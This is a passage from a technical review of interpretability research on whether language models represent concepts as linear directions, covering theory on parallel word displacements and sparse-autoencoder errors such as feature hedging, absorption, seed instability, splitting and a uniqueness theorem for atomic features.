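h · (u_king − u_queen) = k = h · (u_man − u_woman)

Subtracting one side from the other shows that the difference between the two displacements is orthogonal to every such *h*. The two displacements therefore have the same component in the space that these context vectors span, but they may differ outside it.

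Real concepts are rarely independent, and Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict to expect matching odds in every context. Their other argument does without this assumption and relies on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. It concerns contexts that settle the gender, where words of the wrong gender should have zero probability. Softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Let *v* be the displacement from "queen" to "king", and let w₁ and w₀ be the vectors of a male and a female context. Training has to shrink

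L(v) = exp(−w₁ · v) + exp(w₀ · v)

The first term is the odds of "queen" against "king" in the male context, and the second is the odds of "king" against "queen" in the female context. Gradient descent on a loss like this turns *v* towards the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. This direction depends only on the contexts, so the displacement from "woman" to "man" also turns towards it.

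For example, let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₀ = (0, −1), so that L = exp(−v₁) + exp(−v₂). With very small steps, a coordinate that starts at *a* reaches log(t + eᵃ) after training for time *t*. Two displacements that start at right angles, (2, 0) and (0, 3), become (6.92, 6.91) and (6.91, 6.93) by t = 1,000, and are then almost parallel. The starting points matter less and less as both vectors grow.

This theorem assumes that the context vectors are fixed. If they are trained too, and all the vectors start orthogonal and equally long, the displacement between the two contexts also aligns with the displacement between the words. A concept's reading vector and steering vector would then have the same direction. Both results cover only the part of the training objective that involves contexts that determine a single concept.

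In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly generated dependencies between them, the displacements for a concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. Jiang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2 on pairs of translated sentences. For French and Spanish, the average displacement between sentences was more closely aligned with the matching displacement between words than with unrelated ones, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations.

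The theory assumes that each concept has two values, and therefore only one displacement. It doesn't predict whether a network would put the seven days of the week on a line or around a circle, which limits its use in judging the rival accounts.

### The layers the theory leaves out

Like the proofs of Park and colleagues, this derivation applies only to the last layer of a transformer, because activations from earlier layers still pass through nonlinear blocks.

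Yet the evidence for linear features is strongest in the middle layers. Tigges and colleagues found that directions from their made-up reviews transferred best to real reviews at intermediate layers, and Gurnee and Tegmark's probes stopped improving about halfway through the models. Lee and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and others in which probing and steering features including refusal and sycophancy worked best at layer 15 of 28. They also note that reports of nonlinear representations most often concern the last layer, where the theory would lead us to expect linear ones.

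The residual stream adds up the outputs of the model's layers, so a vector added at a middle layer is still part of the final sum and directly affects the token scores. Ignoring normalisation, this direct effect is the same whichever layer we add the vector to. If steering works better in the middle layers, the advantage must come from how the later blocks respond to the vector, which the theory doesn't describe.

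Lee and colleagues mention a proposal by Henighan and Olah that networks tend to form representations from which they can retrieve information with little computation. This would apply at every layer, because attention and feedforward blocks both begin by multiplying the activation by a matrix, but Lee and colleagues consider the proposal largely speculative. For now, Jiang and colleagues' theory gives a good reason to expect parallel displacements between output vectors. It gives much less support to sparse autoencoders that work on middle layers, like the one for Claude 3 Sonnet.

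### How often the training data mention a fact

There is some evidence about *when* linear structure forms in the middle layers. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital. For each relation they looked for a single linear map

o ≈ Ws + b

from the activation *s* of the subject ("France") at a middle layer to the final activation *o* from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). They estimated *W* and *b* from eight examples, by averaging the derivatives of the model's own computation. To test a map, they used it to edit a subject's activation so that the model would predict a different object, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The success rate of these edits is evidence about use as well as reading.

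The success rate rose with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training text (correlation 0.82). It averaged above 90% once the subjects and objects in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, where the researchers could follow training, relations that passed the threshold early also had good linear maps early.

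Merullo and colleagues present this as a correlation and make no causal claim, because testing one would require retraining models on altered data. Even if co-occurrence had a causal effect, it would not favour straight lines in general, since other researchers derive curved manifolds from co-occurrence statistics. A model can also know facts without having a good linear map for them. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average, but edits with the linear map worked in only 44% of cases. It is not known how the model recalls the rest.

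## Feature hedging and feature absorption in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can learn wrong directions even when every feature in the network is linear. In feature hedging, for example, a latent mixes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. Hedging occurs even in artificial data that satisfy the linear representation hypothesis exactly, so finding it in a language model's autoencoder isn't evidence against the hypothesis. But it makes autoencoders a less reliable test of the hypothesis, because a latent that mixes two concepts may reflect how the network represents them or only an error in the autoencoder.

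### One latent for two features

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated the error with an autoencoder that has a single latent. Suppose two features have orthogonal unit directions f₁ and f₂, and the second occurs only with the first, as "poodle" occurs only with "dog". The activation is f₁ with probability 0.3, f₁ + f₂ with probability 0.1, and zero otherwise.

The autoencoder is tied, meaning that it uses the same vector *l*, of length one, as encoder and decoder. It rebuilds an activation *x* as (l · x) l, and its squared error is

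‖x‖² − (l · x)²

Ideally, *l* would equal f₁, the more common feature. Let it tilt towards f₂ by an angle θ, so that l = cos θ f₁ + sin θ f₂. The error is then sin²θ when the first feature is alone, and 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 − sin 2θ when both are present. The expected error is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

which is smallest when tan 2θ = 2/3, at about 17 degrees.

| Tilt | Error, first feature alone | Error, both features | Expected error |
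|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (correct latent) | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 17° | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0 | 0.150 |

A small tilt adds error proportional to θ² when the first feature occurs alone, but reduces the error on the pair in proportion to θ. Some tilt therefore always lowers the overall error, however rarely the second feature occurs. If we swap the two probabilities, so that the features usually occur together, the best tilt rises to 40 degrees and the error falls from 0.300 to 0.046.

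A sparsity penalty doesn't help here. The second feature never occurs alone, so tilting the latent towards it never makes the latent fire on additional inputs. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1, the best angle moves by less than 0.2 degrees.

Chanin and colleagues also trained such an autoencoder on data in which the first feature occurred 25% of the time and the second accompanied it in 20% of those cases. The same calculation predicts that the latent's component along f₂ will be 0.24 times its component along f₁, and the ratio in the trained latent was about a quarter.

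### Correlated features and the decoder bias

Hedging doesn't require one feature to imply the other. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 exactly when the first feature is present, and consider only the part of the activation along f₂. The decoder can output two values there. When the latent is off, it outputs its constant offset, or bias, and when the latent is on, it adds the latent's own component. Squared error is smallest when each value equals the average strength of the second feature in those cases. The latent's component along f₂ should therefore be

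P(second, given first) − P(second, given no first)

and the bias should contain the rest. For the four cases that Chanin and colleagues studied, this gives:

| Relation of the features | P(second, given first) | P(second, given no first) | f₂ in the bias | f₂ in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Second implies first | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
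| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The trained autoencoders followed this pattern. With independent features, the latent matched f₁ and the bias contained f₂ at a strength of 0.2. With anti-correlated features, the latent also contained a negative component of f₂.

For positively correlated features, a strong enough L1 penalty removed the hedging. A latent that tilts towards f₂ also fires when the second feature occurs alone, and the penalty adds to the loss each time it does. The penalty did not remove hedging for anti-correlated features, because a negative component in the encoder never makes a latent fire more often. In both cases, an autoencoder with two latents learned the two true features, so the missing latent caused the hedging.

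### Absorption

When every feature has its own latent but some features imply others, a different error occurs, called feature absorption. A general latent fails to fire where a more specific latent fires in its place.

Suppose f₁ and f₂ now each have a latent, and the second feature still occurs only with the first. The correct solution represents f₁ + f₂ with two latents of strength 1, at an L1 penalty of 2λ. But the second latent could reconstruct the same activation alone, with a penalty of 1.41λ, by using the decoder vector (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and firing with strength √2. The first latent must then stay off when both features are present. It does so if its encoder vector is f₁ − f₂, whose dot product with f₁ + f₂ is zero. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favors the one with the lower penalty. In a TopK autoencoder, this solution uses one of the *k* active latents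 instead of two.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in Gemma-2-2b, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, using an autoencoder from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of cases it detects, was 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder vector contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly.

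Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect once the "starts with S" component had been taken out of that latent. So the model was using the first-letter information, which the autoencoder had encoded in the "short" latent rather than in a "starts with S" latent.

Hedging and absorption differ in nearly every respect:

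| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Pressure for sparsity |
| Latents | One feature lacks a latent | Both features have one |
| Relation needed | Any correlation | One feature implies the other |
| Wider dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |
| Encoder and decoder | Both contain the same mixture | General latent: wrong encoder, correct decoder. Specific latent: correct encoder, mixed decoder |

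*A is for Absorption* reports absorption in every language-model autoencoder it tested, including hundreds of public ones. The absorption rate rose with width and sparsity. The paper's measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases in which the general latents do not activate at all and a single other latent clearly takes over.

### Measuring hedging in language models

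We don't know a language model's true features, so we can't directly measure how far a latent deviates from the feature it should represent. Chanin and colleagues instead looked for an effect that reducing hedging should have. If a latent contains part of a missing feature, giving that feature its own latent should remove that part from the original latent.

Hedging degree compares two copies of a trained autoencoder after further training on the same text, with 64 new latents added to only one copy. For each original latent, it takes the difference between the latent's decoder vectors in the two copies and projects this difference onto the space spanned by the 64 new decoder vectors. From the length of that projection, it subtracts the length of the difference's projection onto the space spanned by 64 random vectors, then averages the results over all original latents. A positive value means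 that the original latents changed along the new directions by more than expected by chance. The measure uses decoder vectors because absorption leaves the general latent's decoder unchanged.

Autoencoders trained on middle layers of Gemma-2-2b and the smaller Llama-3.2-1b, with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, all showed some hedging. The degree of hedging fell steeply with width and was highest at 4,096 latents and below. BatchTopK autoencoders hedged more than L1 ones, perhaps because the L1 penalty suppresses hedging between positively correlated features. The choice of layer made little difference.

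In one example, adding a single latent to an autoencoder with 8,192 latents produced one that fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent whose component in the new latent's direction shrank the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links but also for other files.

Hedging degree doesn't measure what fraction of a latent is wrong, and its value depends on how many latents are added. Interpreting it also requires assuming that features are linear. If a model's features were curved, adding latents along a curve could also shift the neighbouring latents. The results fit the theory well, particularly the decrease in hedging degree in wider SAEs, but they don't rule out other causes.

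A latent can remain recognisable despite hedging. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves that, with suitable sparsity, even an undersized dictionary approximately recovers the most common features. This result is compatible with hedging because a latent that tilts by 17 degrees still has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the correct direction.

### Too few active latents

An autoencoder can have a latent for every feature and still mix them if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied this by varying L0, the average number of active latents per input. They created data from five orthogonal features, with two active on average, and made one feature correlate with the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five. When they started another at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it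 away from that solution. The latents for the four features gained a positive component of the fifth, or a negative one when the correlation was negative.

*Feature Hedging: Correlated Features Break Narrow Sparse Autoencoders* predicts that the negative components will be especially common in language models, because most topics rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component for "Harry Potter". Steering with such a latent would push the model in a direction that corresponds to no concept.

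In a larger test, with 50 features and 11 active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited autoencoders to five active latents. The trained autoencoder mixed features and had a squared error of 2.73. Under the same limit, an autoencoder with the true feature directions had an error of 4.88. They prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent moves away from it. This undermines the common practice of ranking autoencoders by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which would reject the correct dictionary here.

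An L0 above the true value also mixed features, but it left many latents correct, while an L0 below the true value damaged all of them. For autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, probing worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so their latents may mix features more than necessary.

### The tradeoff in Matryoshka autoencoders

Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the activation without the rest. If a general latent stayed off for "short", this reconstruction would lose the first-letter information. But the first few latents form a very narrow autoencoder, which makes them prone to hedging.

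Hedging adds a positive component of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, and absorption adds a negative one. Chanin and colleagues therefore weighted each nested part's reconstruction error separately, so that the two effects could cancel. They tested this on a general feature with three equally common specific features, using an inner part that contained a single latent. When the inner part's error had a weight of zero, the latents showed absorption, and when the weight was very large, they showed hedging. At 0.25, the latents were almost correct. When the three specific features occurred with different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. The best compromise left some hedging of the most common feature and some absorption of the rarest.

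On Gemma-2-2b, the researchers trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with five nested parts, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and gave each part 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. Over ten training runs, absorption stayed low, and the autoencoder did better than both an ordinary one and an equally weighted Matryoshka on three measures: sparse probing (classifying a concept from one or a few latents), feature splitting, and targeted probe perturbation. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting the latents for one class damages the probe for that class without damaging the others. Weights closer to equal did better on a fourth measure, spurious correlation removal, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

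A later paper by the first author, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), weakens part of this evidence by testing the measures on artificial data with known features. At its standard setting, targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an autoencoder's decoder matched the true directions. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones, so its disagreement with the other measures may mean little. The case for reweighting now depends mainly on sparse probing and feature splitting. Sparse probing tracked the true quality reasonably well, although the standard version with one latent ranked a different autoencoder first in each of three training runs when Chanin compared similar Matryoshka autoencoders.

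### Comparisons with probes and other baselines

If latents match a model's concepts, they should make good classifier inputs, especially when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression on them. The competing methods, including logistic regression, used the model's activations directly.

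They then tested whether adding latent-based probes to a researcher's options would improve results. For each task, they chose the method with the best score on validation data and measured it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a latent-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding the probes also brought no average gain when data was scarce or unbalanced. When the training data contained wrong labels, a latent-based probe did no better than logistic regression. On eight tasks where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example by being in another language, latent-based probes often did worse.

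Some studies report an advantage for autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, attributes part of the disagreement to the choice of baseline. One study that reported an advantage compared its classifiers with probes that use only the last token's activation. When Kantamneni and colleagues added baselines that combine information from all tokens, the apparent advantage shrank.

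Steering results are also mostly unfavourable. In a 2026 benchmark that the survey describes, researchers tried to control which language Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replied in. Adding the difference between average activations scored 84.5 on a scale that combines use of the correct language with relevance, while the same method applied to an autoencoder's latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that we can't attribute the whole difference to the autoencoder. Chanin cites earlier work by Wu and others in which steering with autoencoders did worse than both prompting and steering with differences of averages.

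Good probing scores don't show that an autoencoder has found a model's features, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values. In probing with five latents, their scores came within 3–8% of those of fully trained autoencoders.

### How much of the gap hedging explains

Sparse autoencoders can do worse than probes even when all features are linear. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations in 768 dimensions from 16,384 linear features, with correlations and hierarchies between the features, and trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on them. The best design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, detected the features with an average F1 score of about 0.88, while logistic regression probes on the same activations reached 0.974. *SynthSAEBench* concludes that the bottleneck lies in the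 autoencoders and not in the linear representation hypothesis. However, the experiment can't show that features in real networks are linear, because it used only synthetic data built from linear features.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from hedging. Chanin and colleagues only suspect that it is one of the main causes. In the synthetic data, stronger correlations improved reconstruction and made the latents worse at detecting features, as expected from hedging, but detection declined only slightly. The Matryoshka autoencoder also performed best on this data, even though its inner parts should hedge more than an ordinary autoencoder, which suggests that absorption did more harm than hedging.

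If hedging were the main problem, wider autoencoders should make much better probes, because hedging falls steeply with width. Kantamneni and colleagues found that width mattered relatively little, although absorption, which increases with width, could have offset the benefit. Higher L0 did help. They used the highest L0 available at each width, but this may still have been too low (one of their autoencoders had an L0 of 114).

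Another possible cause is the encoder, which computes all latents in a single pass. In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, a single pass through a ReLU gave wrong values for the features whenever two were active. Sparse coding avoids this by searching separately for the few dictionary vectors that reconstruct each activation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a small example with three features, two active at a time. Sparse coding recovered all three up to scale, while even an autoencoder trained on the true feature values failed on a combination outside its training data. Linear probes also failed on new combinations when there were more features than dimensions.

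But a better search doesn't guarantee better features. *SynthSAEBench* included an autoencoder that selects its latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. It reconstructed activations better than any other design but was poor at recovering the true features, apparently because it used the small overlaps between feature directions to reduce its error. To measure how much of the gap to probes comes from hedging, researchers would have to remove hedging from a language model's autoencoder without changing anything else and see how far the gap closes. The reweighted Matryoshka comes closest to this, but its weights also change absorption.

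## Whether language models have a fixed set of linear features

We can't tell from an autoencoder's errors whether a language model has a fixed set of features. If the model does build its activations from a fixed set of directions, the features must fit into the available dimensions, and separate attempts to find them should broadly agree. Recent proofs show that a very large number of features can fit, but separate attempts often disagree, and researchers differ on why.

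### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a layer needs if the next layer is to read its features linearly. Suppose a model has *m* features, of which at most *k* are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. Feature *j* has a representation vector aⱼ, which the model adds to the activation, and a probe vector bⱼ, which reads the feature's strength. The reading for feature *i* is

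bᵢ · h = zᵢ (bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other active features and is the interference. Every reading has to be within ε of the true strength, for every possible combination of *k* features.

One solution is to pick random unit vectors and use each as both a feature's representation and its probe. In enough dimensions, no two have a dot product above ε/k, so *k* active features can't produce interference above ε. The proof implies that about 4k² ln(m)/ε² dimensions are enough. No other choice of vectors does much better, because the number of dimensions must be at least proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k). Nonlinear decoding needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, so linear decoding needs roughly *k* times as many.

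For example, for a million features with five active at once, the formula gives about 5,500 dimensions when ε is 0.5, which is enough to tell a present feature from an absent one. Increasing the total to a trillion features only doubles this, to 11,000. Keeping the total at a million but having ten active at once quadruples it, to 22,000. The number of features active at once therefore matters far more than the total number.

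With 64 active features, a typical setting for an autoencoder, the formula requires about 900,000 dimensions, many more than the few thousand in the models studied here. But this covers the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. With random vectors, positive and negative interference mostly cancel, and the typical error is about √(k/n) in *n* dimensions, or 0.125 for 64 active features in 4,096 dimensions. A model of realistic size could therefore read most of its features correctly most of the time, though not all of them on every input.

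Adding an offset and a nonlinearity such as ReLU to the probes doesn't avoid the lower bound. The features' representation vectors have to be nearly orthogonal only if they and the probes all have lengths close to one. Garg and colleagues add one long vector to every representation vector and another, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every probe. The representation vectors become almost parallel, but the probes' readings stay accurate.

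These results show that models could have many linear features, but not that they use them. If the next layer has a few thousand neurons, it can directly read only a few thousand features. Garg and colleagues take this as a sign that layers do more than extract features one by one.

### Different seeds and different data

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed and paired up their latents. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. This is a fairly loose standard, since it allows matching vectors to be up to 46 degrees apart.

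Two autoencoders trained with different random seeds on a feedforward block in Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of them. Two trained on a block in Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents each, shared 30%. Larger autoencoders shared a smaller fraction of their latents. Among nine Pythia autoencoders trained with different seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had clear meanings, so a single training run misses features that people could interpret.

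Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than the figures from Paulo and Belrose, partly because only the decoder vectors had to match. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. About 8% were still unstable after training on ten billion tokens.

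The unstable latents mattered less. Deleting them did little harm to reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. They fired less often, and mostly on things like punctuation and word fragments. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatically generated descriptions of the latents could still score well. Stability, unlike a high description score, therefore seems to depend on something the model learned in training.

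Some instability is compatible with linear features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs spanned similar lower-dimensional spaces, as if each run had different axes for the same space. They reproduced this with 100 artificial linear features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them crowded into a plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. But features crowded in this way are far from orthogonal, so they don't fit the usual form of the hypothesis. Curved features could also cause this kind of instability.

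Autoencoders can also activate different latents on the same input, even when their dictionaries are similar. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M. Paired decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but only 40% of the latents that were active in at least one of two autoencoders on an input were active in both.

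They then tried to fix this by allowing negative coefficients, discouraging overlap between decoder vectors that are used together, and giving the encoder five steps instead of one. On artificial data built from 4,096 linear features, agreement on the active latents rose from 11% to 99.7%. The starting figure was low partly because the data contained negative coefficients, which the standard version can't represent. On Pythia, the same changes improved reconstruction but lowered agreement slightly, to 38%. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training, but it would also happen if Pythia's activations had no unique sparse decomposition. This result is therefore among the more worrying ones for the hypothesis.

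The latents an autoencoder learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma-2-2B autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of latents had a strict match in the larger run, and with 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already close to that of the larger run, so an autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations well even when most of its individual latents have yet to settle.

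### Feature splitting

Features differ more systematically between dictionaries of different sizes. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger autoencoder replace a broad latent in a small one. The classic example is a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, which split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied splitting by moving latents between autoencoders trained on GPT-2. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller one with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller autoencoder usually improved its reconstruction, so they captured information it had missed altogether. We would expect this if a larger dictionary finds more of a fixed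 list of features.

The remaining latents fit that picture less well, because some resembled combinations of several latents in the smaller dictionary. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of an autoencoder with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Across the decoder vectors, parts like these explained about 55% of the variance, so the larger dictionary's latents weren't simply sums of them.

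Training an autoencoder to use few latents at a time can lead it to learn combinations of features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and shape, uses two to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, uses only one. In an extreme example from Shi and colleagues, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of autoencoder gives a unique and complete list of basic features, and they are unsure whether such a list exists.

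### The uniqueness theorem

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg replied to these objections in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* vectors from one fixed dictionary, with non-negative strengths. They also require that no combination of up to 2*K* of the vectors comes close to cancelling out, because otherwise two different sets of features could produce the same activation. The triangle of three features in two dimensions meets this condition for *K* = 1 but not for *K* = 2, since its three vectors sum to zero. The classical results reviewed in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) need only the weaker condition that any 2*K* vectors are linearly independent.

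If the features also occur in rich enough combinations, the theorem rules out most competing dictionaries:

- No dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly can get by with fewer than *K* active features.
- One with fewer vectors in total must use at least 2K active features on some inputs.
- One with the same size and the same *K* must be identical, apart from the order of its vectors.

Peng and colleagues call the features in this unique dictionary atomic. They compare a dictionary to a vocabulary. Suppose you often see a tree next to a sidewalk, so you use one word instead of two and call the scene a "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, you then need a second word, as in "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Your vocabulary still has two words, as it would with "tree" and "sidewalk", but your description of a lone tree is twice as long.

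The assumption of rich combinations excludes the apparent counterexample of the blue square, which nine combined latents represent with one active latent and six separate latents represent with two. If "blue" and "square" always have strength one, every blue square has the same activation, and one latent can reproduce it. If their strengths vary independently, the activations of blue squares fill a two-dimensional region, which no finite set of single directions can cover. The theorem therefore depends on features that vary in strength. It also requires every possible set of *K* features to occur together, which is unrealistic for language, since few texts are both French poetry and base64.

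### The recovery principle

Real autoencoders are too small to contain every feature, and they reproduce activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature *i* is active. For a dictionary of size *m*, let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features outside the *m* most common. The dictionary then approximately recovers every feature with

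pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m*. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and more features qualify. This would explain much of the disagreement between autoencoders, because only the most common features have to match, and different data make different features common.

The assumptions about which features occur together are weaker here. For any two features, each must sometimes occur without the other, but not every combination has to occur. But exactly *K* features must be active on every input, and the autoencoder must use the same *K* and have an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

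The guarantee is also weak. If the share of inputs containing a feature is inversely proportional to the square of the feature's frequency rank, the theorem covers roughly the √(m/C) most common features. Even with C = 1, that would be 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 and 362 for one of 131,072. Autoencoders recovered many more in the researchers' simulations.

A third theorem allows for hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "dog" implies a general one such as "pet". Hierarchies are harder to handle because the two features can't vary independently. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) connects this dependence to splitting. It finds that dictionary learning preserves a feature if switching it off leaves the range of the other features unchanged. "Pet" doesn't meet this condition, because switching it off also switches off "dog".

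Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough dictionary still has latents that fire on nearly the right inputs for both the general and the specific feature. It need not have the right directions, however. If "dog" implies "pet", then for any λ ≥ 0

z₁a_pet + z₂a_dog = (z₁ + λz₂) a_pet + z₂(a_dog − λa_pet)

Both sides give the same activation with the same number of active features, but they use different directions for "dog". So in a hierarchy, the theory determines when a feature is active but not the exact direction of the more specific feature.

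This predicts an unusual pattern of splitting. An autoencoder with only one latent to represent pets, dogs and cats learns a general mixture. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and the general latent disappears. With three, it can learn each feature separately, so the general latent should return.

### Three tests

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors from each model.

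The first test was whether features persist as dictionaries grow. In the autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in each of the five larger ones. When the researchers compared the inputs on which latents fired instead, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. The Gemini results for three sizes show how persistence compares with the effect of changing the seed:

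| Latents | Matched with another seed at the same size | Matched in every larger autoencoder | Number of larger autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 8 |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 5 |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 2 |

The headline figure of about 70% comes from a favourable size. At 32,768 latents, nearly half of the directions depend on the seed, much as Paulo and Belrose found. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees matches only for common features, but the theory also sets no minimum share of matches needed to pass the test. It predicts more specifically that common features should persist more often than rare ones, and at the larger sizes they clearly did.

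The second test compared autoencoders with 16,384 latents trained on five different collections of text. Any two autoencoders shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis (PCA), the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero. Some of the overlap is expected because one of the five collections contained the other four. PCA is also a weak baseline, since its directions must be orthogonal and depend on the overall variance of the data. A better comparison would be a method such as k-means, which groups similar texts without assuming that features add up.

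The third test looked for general and specific features together, in the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. At every level of these hierarchies, the best single latent was on average most accurate at 65,536 or 131,072 latents. In some cases, a general feature disappeared and returned as predicted. The table shows how often the Gemini latent for words starting with "a" fired on words with four different beginnings:

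| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of those words. But the larger autoencoders also had more active latents per input (128 instead of 32). When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller autoencoders 128 too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work on L0. The return of the general feature is therefore not good evidence for an effect of dictionary size.

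### Other explanations for shared features

Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream of a language model. Embedding models are trained to give related texts similar vectors, which may make their features tidier than those of a model that predicts the next token.

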